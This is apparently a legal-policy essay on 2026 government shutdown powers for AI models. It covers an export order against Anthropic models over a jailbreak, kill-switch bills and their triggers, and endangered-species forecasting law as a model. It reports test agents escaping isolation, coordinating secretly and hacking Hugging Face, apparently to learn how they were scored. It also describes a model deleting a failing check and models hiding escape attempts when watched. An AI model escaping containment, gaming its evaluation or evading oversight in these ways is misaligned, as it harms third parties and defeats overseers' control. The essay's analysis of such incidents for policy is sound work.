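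In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters probably thought the government lacked this power, but legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government can point to distillation, in which foreign companies question a model many thousands of times and use the answers to train another model that copies its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it may not be so different from handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that under the regulations, releasing an ordinary finished program to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export, even though someone can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something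 like its source code.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some of the model's answers would themselves be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, including some hacking tools, so a detailed answer about how to build such a tool might qualify. This theory would support a ban on particular outputs better than a ban on the whole model, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

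Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, but an order limited to the weights would have had strange results. Customers never receive the weights, so they could have kept using Fable 5. The order would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein also warns that such controls would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

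This matters for anyone hoping to use export law to slow the trend itself. Recursive self-improvement would take place inside a company, with no customer involved, so a ban on foreign access could leave it untouched. Anthropic could comply by checking citizenship and go on training. A control on weights would slow the research only by removing foreign staff, which is a crude way to control its pace.

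### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he found the safeguards adequate for these users but reserved the right to change the terms and the list. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the whole requirement, ending eighteen days of controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after a nineteen-day shutdown.

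Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research.

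The settlement makes the stated reason harder to accept. If officials believed that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit Fable 5, a filter against one jailbreak should not have reassured them much, because Anthropic says people will probably find others. The government's tests may have revealed something it has not disclosed. The administration may also have mainly wanted a cooperative company. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills.

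Whatever its motive, the order has probably made developers less likely to turn down a voluntary review, since they could lose their main product in ninety minutes. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the June executive order.

There is a serious argument for issuing the order quickly, since a dangerous hacking tool could spread in days, long before any rule was ready. harmoniousdiscourse criticises the order but compares this reasoning to John Locke's example of pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke also warned that a ruler who uses such a power well sets a precedent for a worse ruler.

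Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a statute to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, none could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make a model that cannot be jailbroken. On the published evidence, the company's argument is stronger than the government's. The "unacceptable risk" test does not distinguish a defect that every product has from one that makes a particular product dangerous.

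De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but proposes that the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review, explain each decision in writing, let the developer appeal, and allow the release if the review runs out of time. The last rule would keep the government from blocking a release by delaying its review. The June order had no such limit. Lutnick's letter had no end date, and according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the restrictions would have lasted until the agency sent another letter.

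The shutdown also did less damage because it was short. METR later estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubles every 129 days. At that rate it grows by about 10% in eighteen days, so Anthropic lost little ground to rivals. Its customers suffered more. The Congressional Research Service found that the withdrawal had renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American AI, according to MeriTalk (2026). In the same report, it said Congress could pass new legislation or wait for the courts. Some proposals from 2026 would give officials explicit power to shut down a model.

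Lutnick based the order on what one released model could do, so it does not show that a trend alone would be enough. But an official relying only on the 2026 record could more easily show an "unacceptable risk" than meet a test that requires a date. She could argue that models are improving so quickly that by the time a spy agency has obtained one, it will be too late to control its successor. She would still need some evidence that foreign services were likely to obtain the models, and the record has none.

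### Calling AI an emergency

European law sets a higher bar for declaring an emergency, at least when a government wants to suspend human rights. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows this in wartime or in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the European Court of Human Rights requires the emergency to be actual or imminent. *A and others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned a British law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government suspended the right to liberty, but the judges accepted that there was an emergency. They held that imminence does not oblige a state to "wait for disaster to strike before taking measures to deal with it", and that courts should mainly look at what the government knew at the time. Britain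 still lost because the judges found it disproportionate to lock up foreigners while leaving British suspects at large. A government could use the case to argue that an AI emergency can exist before any catastrophe. But Britain had intelligence about an organisation that had just killed thousands of people and wanted to kill more, and no such enemy appears in the 2026 record.

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he admitted the experts' fears might be misplaced, but thought the danger was serious enough to act on now. He plans in January to reintroduce a bill that would, among other things, ban superintelligence.

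The speech had no legal effect, since only the president can declare an emergency under the 1976 Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledges that Sanders did not invoke emergency powers but objects to the word "emergency." It says that people have feared thinking machines since at least the 1950s, and that some worried in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, a model that now seems basic. It argues that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent good outcomes along with bad ones. It also warns that if politicians call ordinary progress an emergency, the public may take less notice of a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack.

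The GPT-2 example is a fair warning about overconfident forecasts, but it is less relevant to the present, because people who worry now can point to models that complete sixteen-hour tasks. Nobody could show anything similar in 2019. The cry-wolf argument is stronger, although presidents have kept dozens of emergencies going for years without losing the power to declare new ones. The public may stop heeding warnings long before the government's legal powers weaken.

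Cato's objection applies less to Sanders than it would to a president. Sanders was asking Congress to debate and pass a law, which is the ordinary process that an imminence requirement protects. He can call the matter an emergency to hurry his colleagues, but they remain free to disagree.

Kevin Frazier, also at Cato, is more worried about officials who could act alone. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), he warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before an emergency happens. The June order is the best evidence for his concern, although the Commerce Department never declared an emergency. It used an export rule to much the same effect, based on evidence the public has not seen.

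The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish known risks from speculative ones, where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative. Until more evidence settles the question, they would focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would build it through measures such as better defences against hacking and disease, and more public information about what AI systems are doing. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because that would concentrate power and leave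 everyone exposed if one of them failed.

The shutdown in June illustrates their last point, because one letter deprived defenders around the world of a tool they were using. Their argument about slow adoption is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, because a company can put AI to work on its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Judging by its figures, Anthropic seems to have done so within months. Still, the distinction between known and speculative risk describes the 2026 record well, since that record measures only the growth in capability.

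Frazier has also argued for deciding now how to limit the government's powers if it ever declares an AI emergency. Under the 1976 Act, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. For AI, Congress could instead make any emergency order expire after a few weeks unless both houses vote to extend it. The government could then act on the day it discovered a dangerous model, but would need Congress's approval to continue a shutdown beyond those few weeks.

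## The 2026 proposals to let governments shut down AI models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules to force two Anthropic models offline. LawAI took no side on whether the order was wise, but thought it was a serious problem that the government had been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers not designed for advanced AI. It urged Congress to legislate. By the end of November, members of Congress and a panel advising California's governor had proposed several powers to shut down a model. Each proposal has a trigger, the condition that must be met before an official may act. Depending on the proposal, the harm must already have happened, be about to happen, or only be likely.

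### California's reporting law

California already has an imminence rule for AI, but it only affects reporting. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers of large models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers normally have fifteen days to report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

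A developer that wrongly sees an imminent risk loses little, because it has only sent a report too early. The harder condition to meet is that an incident the law recognises must already have happened. CalMatters says the law sets a high bar, covering deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means at least fifty deaths, the use of chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The 24-hour deadline therefore speeds up reports of things that have already gone wrong, but does little to encourage warnings about a first accident.

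One forward-looking duty in the law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. California officials could learn from these summaries how much a company estimates AI is speeding up its research. The public would not see the estimate, because the law exempts these assessments from the state's public records act, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The officials who read it could not order the company to do anything.

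In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch" for their models and undergo outside audits. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. He was responding to several incidents in which AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and attacked other organisations.

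### The attack on Hugging Face

The best known of these incidents took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The test used an unreleased model.

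The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

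A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage falls below SB 53's threshold, so advocates of stricter rules want California to lower it. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. A lawsuit can make a company pay for what its agents did, but it comes months too late to stop them.

### The trigger words compared

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who had just won a leadership post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

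A second U.S. House bill from July, *The Frontier Act* (H.R. 9925), is mainly about audits and incident reports. It also contains an emergency power that applies when there is a "catastrophic risk", according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Two more proposals followed in November. California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. Then two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

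The wording for California comes from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law | an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the developer must report within 24 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | in committee | "a covered incident has occurred" | Homeland Security may order measures up to a shutdown |
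| FRONTIER Act | sponsor rewriting it | "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of other catastrophic harm | emergency authority |
| SAFE AI Act | outline | "a serious and immediate danger" | emergency authority to stop the model |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | recommendation | "an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control" | the state may order an immediate halt |

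A comparison of these triggers should also cover the orders they allow, because a loose trigger does less harm if the order is narrow, brief and easy to challenge.

### Who decides, and for how long

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no standard of proof. Much of the evidence would come from the company, which would have to report an incident within fifteen days of learning of it, though the Secretary could also subpoena documents and question witnesses.

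An order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so immediacy would affect how severe the order could be. The power to issue one would depend only on whether the incident had happened. The Secretary could order a company to cut off one user, stop a model from answering anybody, or shut it down entirely. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

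The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within sixty days of its issuance. The order would have no expiration date and would last until the Secretary withdrew it or the court overturned it. Emergency orders to power plants, by contrast, are limited to ninety days. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order, but Congress could end an order only by passing a law.

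California's panel proposed tighter limits, according to UA.News. State officials would need "compelling evidence" and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, while judges reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update the state's guidance. If the legislature wrote "credible" instead of "compelling", an official could act on one employee's plausible report.

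The state would also have to give the company a chance to act first. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that it would also apply when the company is unable to act, and describes a general shutdown as a last resort. Developers would have to prepare for a shutdown by working out with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent testers would check that the procedure worked. The state's report acknowledges that a model already running on someone else's servers would be hard to disable.

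Jacobs promised "strong government oversight and due process" for the SAFE AI Act but did not name the official who would decide, describe any court review or say when an order would expire. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

Federal law could also override what California enacts. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was preparing a version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

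### Why the Kill Switch Act may miss the July attack

A covered incident under the Kill Switch Act must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of a structured test.

The government would reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill supports this argument a little by defining red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an environment isn't controlled if 700 agents can use it to break into another company. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that phrase doesn't require control, so a badly isolated evaluation could still qualify. A judge would probably try to avoid the perverse result of a company escaping the law because it built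 its test carelessly, but the company would still have a serious argument based on the bill's wording.

A second obstacle is that the bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released the model in the July test, so it had earned nothing. If "technology" means a particular model, one that went on sale in January 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, and its maker could not be covered until January 2028. By then, the time horizon of the best models would be about seven times longer if it doubled every 129 days, as METR estimates. If "technology" means all of a company's AI products, both problems shrink. The bill would have the Secretary update these definitions every year, which might fix the problem without new legislation.

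The copy of the bill that Lieu published is dated 13 July, which helps explain the gap. That was the last day of the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The drafters therefore cannot have written the testing exclusion with Hugging Face in mind, even though news reports presented the attack as the reason for the bill.

The exclusion is useful because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it before the public does. If they faced a shutdown order every time they succeeded, they would test less, or less honestly. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the July attack by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists loss of control as a separate reportable incident and seems to apply the exception for "a designed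 evaluation" only to models that deceive their developers.

The Kill Switch Act is too broad in other places. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is harmed. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a faulty program, and the model deletes the check that exposed the fault so that the program appears to work. This is a common annoyance, and the definition, read literally, would cover it. The Secretary would have to respond proportionately, so a court would probably overturn an order to shut the model down. But the company would be relying on the restraint of the Secretary and a judge, because the Act's trigger would already have been met.

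### How the other triggers would have worked in July

The SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard fits 11 to 13 July, when agents were breaking into a company's computers, but it fits much less well after OpenAI had contained them. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that the agents were its own, so an official who wanted to stop the attack while the danger was immediate would not have known which company to call.

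California's trigger fits the incident best, because hundreds of agents acting together outside their test environment is strong evidence of a serious risk of losing control. The state probably still would not have issued an order, because OpenAI contained the agents once it identified them, and the power is meant for companies that cannot or will not do so. That seems the right outcome if the company tells the truth about what it did.

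An emergency power is useful only if officials hear about the emergency in time. If the Kill Switch Act's fifteen-day reporting deadline had applied and had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, it would have ended on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. California's panel wants to cut the state's deadline from fifteen days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. On the same assumptions, even a 24-hour report would have arrived on 21 July, eight days after the attack had stopped. Faster reporting would have saved two weeks, but no reporting deadline would have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents, which were just as much of a problem.

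Triggers based on incidents also change how developers behave. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer who must report every escape can train the model to stop trying, or can end up with a model that tries only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports either way, so a year with few reports would be weak evidence that a power to act after incidents was enough.

### The 2026 record under each trigger

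The 2026 record is about the speed of AI progress, and none of its six findings describes an incident, so they do not meet the Kill Switch Act's requirement of a covered incident. A time horizon that doubles every four months, or even faster, is not a covered incident. The bill's one forward-looking provision requires the Secretary, when writing rules, to consider whether companies must be able to slow or restrict a model on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But the Secretary could not order a company to use that ability until an incident had occurred.

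The bill also applies to models that companies offer to other people. METR's trend for Anthropic included unreleased models. A company could in principle run a fully automated research programme on a model that no customer had ever used and remain outside the Act, unless it sold another model that brought it under the Act.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the official would have trouble showing that a danger is "immediate". The Supreme Court read a similar word strictly in the hazardous waste case, while the Dutch climate judges read "immediate" to cover floods that were decades away. Drafters who want the Dutch reading would have to write it into the definition, because a court in Washington is unlikely to adopt it on its own.

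The FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" is more promising for an official with only a trend, since "foreseeable" doesn't require a date. Leading researchers and executives have publicly foreseen a catastrophe, and the definition covers developing a model as well as using it. The official would still have to show that a particular developer's model would contribute materially to the harm. The record covers the field as a whole and Anthropic, and METR had rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low. She could use the trend to explain why a small risk today should worry her, but not to prove that the risk from a particular model is already material.

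California's first condition, an imminent catastrophic threat, needs a date that the record cannot supply. The second condition asks for none.

### Whether "a serious risk of losing control" is an imminence test

One can read the second half of California's trigger as another way of describing imminence. The moment people lose control of a system that can copy itself and resist shutdown may be their last chance to prevent whatever it does, even if the deaths come years later. The pesticide law treats a farm worker's exposure in much the same way.

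That argument is a reason to count loss of control as the harm, but it doesn't show that loss of control is close. "A serious risk" is a statement about likelihood, and the trigger as reported gives no period over which to measure it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of escaping its developer's control for as long as the company runs it. The chance is about 1.5% over eighteen months, nearly 10% over ten years and about 26% over thirty. An official could therefore judge the same model safe or seriously dangerous by choosing how far ahead to look.

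The word "or" also suggests that the second condition does not require imminence. If a risk of losing control had to be imminent, the first condition would usually cover it already, since losing control of a very capable system is a catastrophic threat. Judges dislike readings that make part of a sentence redundant. So the natural reading is that the state could act on a serious risk even if no one could say when the harm would occur, much as under Judge Hand's formula.

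However, the rule for ending an order suggests that the danger must be imminent, because officials must rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed. If the state halts a model over a serious risk that was never imminent, either the order should end the day it begins or no event would end it. The panel may have meant the whole power as an emergency measure, with loss of control as its main example. If the legislature keeps both conditions, it will have to write a separate rule for ending an order based on loss of control. For example, the state could lift the order when an independent tester reports that the developer's new safeguards work.

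A strict imminence test also does the least damage when it applies to a shutdown power, so long as officials can see the danger coming. An order that takes effect within a day can wait until the harm is quite near, unlike a rule that takes a year to write. The legislature can address a serious risk of uncertain timing through the ordinary legislative process, and California's report recommends one such measure, which would let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

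The legislature could borrow its time frame from the pesticide law and let officials halt a model if a loss of control is likely before the state could finish an ordinary proceeding. It could fix that period at, say, six months. The model with a 1% annual risk would then have about a 0.5% chance of escaping in that time, and the state could decide whether that was serious enough. An official with only the 2026 record would probably fail this test too, because the record contains no estimate of any model's probability of escape.

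### Guessing under pressure

The obvious objection to a trigger such as "a serious risk of loss of human control" is that it has no agreed definition, so an official would have to interpret it in a hurry. She might receive a 24-hour report on a Saturday night. The developer's engineers say they have contained the problem, but an employee tells her they have not. Hospitals and banks use the model, so a mistaken shutdown could hurt people. Without a definition, her decision may depend on whether she would rather be blamed for a needless shutdown or for a disaster. Huntsman had the same objection to the American rules of engagement.

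Vague wording is also a problem for developers, because a company that doesn't know what will provoke a shutdown order cannot design its tests or safeguards to avoid one. It may find it safer to stay friendly with the officials who can issue the order, as Anthropic did in June.

Detailed definitions, though, can leave out incidents that drafters did not foresee. The Kill Switch Act lists specific events, such as a model getting hold of its own weights, but it may not cover the largest incident of the year because its drafters did not expect agents to attack another company from inside a test. The next serious incident may be just as different from the listed events.

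A legislature could combine the two by writing a general standard into the statute and telling an agency to publish, and regularly revise, a list of events that meet the standard unless the developer shows otherwise. An official would know that she may act on a listed event, but for any other event she would need more evidence to show that it met the general standard. California's plan to investigate after every order and update its guidance would help build that list, although the first official to use the power would have no earlier investigations to draw on.

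A proposed California ballot measure, numbered 25-0034, took roughly this approach. The California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), is dated 4 February. The measure would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission and required companies above a "Frontier Capability Threshold" to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding what their systems could do. According to the measure's text, which the Attorney General published, the commission would have set the threshold by regulation, using "objective, measurable criteria" to identify systems that posed a material risk of harms such as "loss of effective human control". The measure appears to have gone no further, since Newsom's experts were still recommending in November that the state start setting its own safety standards.

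California's legislators return on 7 December and can introduce bills from then. Newsom leaves the question to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A draft needs more work if it is unclear whether agents that leave an evaluation and break into another company's computers would meet its trigger.

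## Threatened species, where the law acts on a forecast

California's panel would let the state halt a model over a serious risk of losing control, but its trigger, as reported, doesn't set a period over which officials should judge that risk. The U.S. Endangered Species Act of 1973 sets one, the "foreseeable future", and lets the government protect an animal that is not in immediate danger but will probably be in danger within that period. Officials have had to work out how far ahead the period extends, and since 2008 they have used forecasts of a warming Arctic to do so.

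### Endangered and threatened

Under the U.S. Code, a species is endangered if it is in danger of extinction now, in all or a significant part of its range. It is threatened if it is "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future". Officials can therefore classify a species as threatened before it is in danger of extinction, if they forecast that it will be.

The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service keep the list. They must decide solely on the best scientific and commercial data available, so they may not leave an animal off because protecting it would be expensive, unlike EPA, which may weigh expense when it regulates a pesticide. They also do not have to show that the harm would occur before some other procedure could finish.

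### The polar bear

In February 2005 the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, petitioned the government to list the polar bear as threatened because of climate change. There were 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears worldwide at the time. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Determination of Threatened Status for the Polar Bear* (2008) rests on three claims: the bears depend on sea ice, mainly as a platform for hunting seals; the ice is shrinking; and climate change will continue to shrink it.

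The best evidence of how the loss of sea ice affects polar bears came from western Hudson Bay in Canada, near the southern edge of their range. The ice there was breaking up about two and a half weeks earlier than it had thirty years before, so the bears spent longer ashore without food. Between 1980 and 2004, the average weight of lone adult females fell by about 65 kilograms. The population fell 22%, from 1,194 in 1987 to 935 in 2004. Researchers projected that the females might stop producing cubs within twenty to thirty years.

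Some evidence seemed to suggest that the bear population was growing. In three communities in Nunavut, 83% of the elders and senior hunters interviewed thought there were more bears than before, because they kept meeting them near villages and camps. But 57% also said the bears were thinner. The agency thought bears were probably coming ashore because the ice had retreated, which would make a shrinking population look like a growing one to people on land.

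Many climate models projected that the Arctic would have no summer ice by mid-century. Measured ice loss already seemed to be about thirty years ahead of the models' average, and in 2007 the Northwest Passage opened completely for the first time on record. The agency treated the gap as a reason for more concern because the models had underestimated how fast the ice would disappear.

The agency decided how far ahead to look by finding when the temperature forecasts diverged. Three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions produced nearly the same temperatures for the next forty to fifty years. After about 2050 the temperatures differed more, because the scenarios were based on different assumptions about population, technology and regulation. The agency chose 45 years. That is also three polar bear generations, which reassured the agency but was not the basis for its choice. One expert reviewer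 would have preferred a hundred years.

### The case against listing a numerous species

The agency listed the bear as threatened in May 2008, and nearly a dozen lawsuits followed. Some plaintiffs said the bear was already endangered. Others, including Alaska and a hunters' club, wanted it off the list. They argued that the agency had never explained how many bears would have to disappear before the species was in danger of extinction. They also cited an earlier ruling that an animal with a very large range can lose much of its habitat and still thrive.

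The D.C. Circuit upheld the listing in March 2013. According to its opinion, *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (FindLaw), the agency had explained how losing this habitat would harm the polar bear, and the judges did not require a numerical estimate. Evidence that some populations would survive past mid-century only showed that the agency had been right to choose "threatened" over "endangered".

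The challengers also objected to two computer models of the bear population. One assumed that the number of bears per square kilometre of ice would never change, an assumption its designers called "almost certainly not valid". The other was an early prototype. The judges allowed both because the agency had disclosed their faults and used them only to confirm the direction and rough size of a decline it had already forecast from other evidence. They also let the agency use "likely" in its ordinary sense, although the challengers wanted the climate panel's definition of 67–90% certainty.

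The ruling is less helpful to an official whose science is in dispute, because the challengers had accepted both the climate science and the bear biology, and the judges asked only whether the agency had reasoned sensibly from its evidence. The Supreme Court later declined to take the case, according to a U.S. government brief.

### Bearded seals and the year 2095

In December 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service listed the bearded seals of the Bering and Chukchi seas as threatened. These seals need ice floes over shallow water, where a mother can nurse her pup and dive to the sea floor for food. Nobody had recorded a decline in their numbers, and the agency could give only a range for the size of the population. The agency relied on projections that spring ice would vanish from several of the seals' birthing areas by 2095.

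The forecasts for the second half of the century varied more than those for earlier decades. The agency ran them under medium and high emissions and checked which climate models matched the observed ice in each sea. Six matched well in the Chukchi Sea, but only one did in the western Bering Sea. The agency published these limits along with its results.

In 2014 a federal judge in Alaska threw out the listing of the bearded seal as threatened, calling it "too speculative and remote". He wanted a predicted fall in the population, a threshold for extinction and the probability of reaching it by a stated time. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016). It held that he had demanded data that did not exist, and that under his approach the agency could not protect a species until it knew the exact year of the tipping point. It read "likely" as more likely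 than not. The listing relied on climate projections to 2100, and Petersen's *Projecting the Future* (2016) notes that no earlier listing had used a forecast reaching within almost fifty years of that date.

This is the closest thing in American law to a ruling that officials may act on a trend without knowing when the harm will come, but two facts limit it. The forecasts up to 2050 already showed devastating losses of ice in the months when the seals breed, so the listing did not depend entirely on the forecasts to 2095. Everyone in the case also agreed that the ice would melt, though they disagreed about how much, how fast and with what effect.

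### How far ahead is foreseeable

The agencies used to stop at 2050 when they assessed the effects of climate change. In 2009 the Interior Department's chief lawyer advised that how far ahead they looked should depend on the data for each species and each threat. The fisheries service followed this advice for the bearded seal, and the Ninth Circuit approved its approach.

A regulation first defined "foreseeable future" in 2019, as extending "only so far into the future as the Services can reasonably determine" that both the threats and the species' responses are likely. In 2024 the agencies changed this to "as far into the future as" they can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and responses. In a November 2025 Federal Register notice, they proposed returning to the 2019 wording because readers could misread the 2024 text as requiring a prediction of either the threats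 or the responses, but not both.

Both versions derive from the 2009 advice, and in most cases they would probably produce the same answer. The older wording would matter most for an animal like the bearded seal, where scientists can forecast the ice much better than how the seals will respond to losing it. The agencies' notice also cites *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear statutes mean. A court could now apply its own reading of "foreseeable future" instead of the agencies', though judges still give agencies room on scientific questions.

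### Duties that officials can adjust

The Act itself forbids people to kill, injure or capture endangered species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2010) explains that the government "may" extend those prohibitions to threatened species, and that it can write a special rule for a single species. Until recently the service gave newly listed threatened species most of the protections by default. A July 2026 rule ended that practice for species listed after 20 August, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions*. Existing protections stay in place. The fisheries service already set duties species by species, according to the consultancy Environmental Science Associates.

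The polar bear's listing had modest effects. Federal agencies had to consult the service about projects that might affect the bears, and American hunters could no longer bring home trophies from Canada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polar Bears*. Native hunters could still kill bears for food, Scientific American reported.

The listing did not address the cause of the melting ice. Mondaq's *Polar Bear Listed as a Threatened Species Under the Endangered Species Act* explains that the service concluded the science could not connect particular sources of greenhouse gas with particular effects on the bears. Another 2026 rule narrows the Act's protection of habitat for every listed animal. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* reports that the agencies will no longer treat habitat damage by itself as prohibited harm to wildlife.

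### Applying the method to AI

The law on threatened species would be a useful model for an official acting on AI trends. Under a similar law, she would not need to say when the danger will arrive, and judges would accept imperfect forecasts if she disclosed their flaws. AI has tended to advance faster than forecasters expected, just as sea ice has tended to shrink faster than they expected. The duties could also start light. A legislature might create a "threatened" stage at which companies have to report their measurements and admit outside testers, and reserve shutdowns for a danger that is already present.

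She could use the polar bear method to choose how far ahead to forecast, by checking how long the forecasts stay close to one another. The table starts from a time horizon of sixteen hours and projects it forward at each of the three doubling times in METR's January figures.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 66 hours | 275 hours | about 4,700 hours |
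| 131 days | 42 hours | 110 hours | about 760 hours |
| 196 days | 31 hours | 58 hours | about 210 hours |

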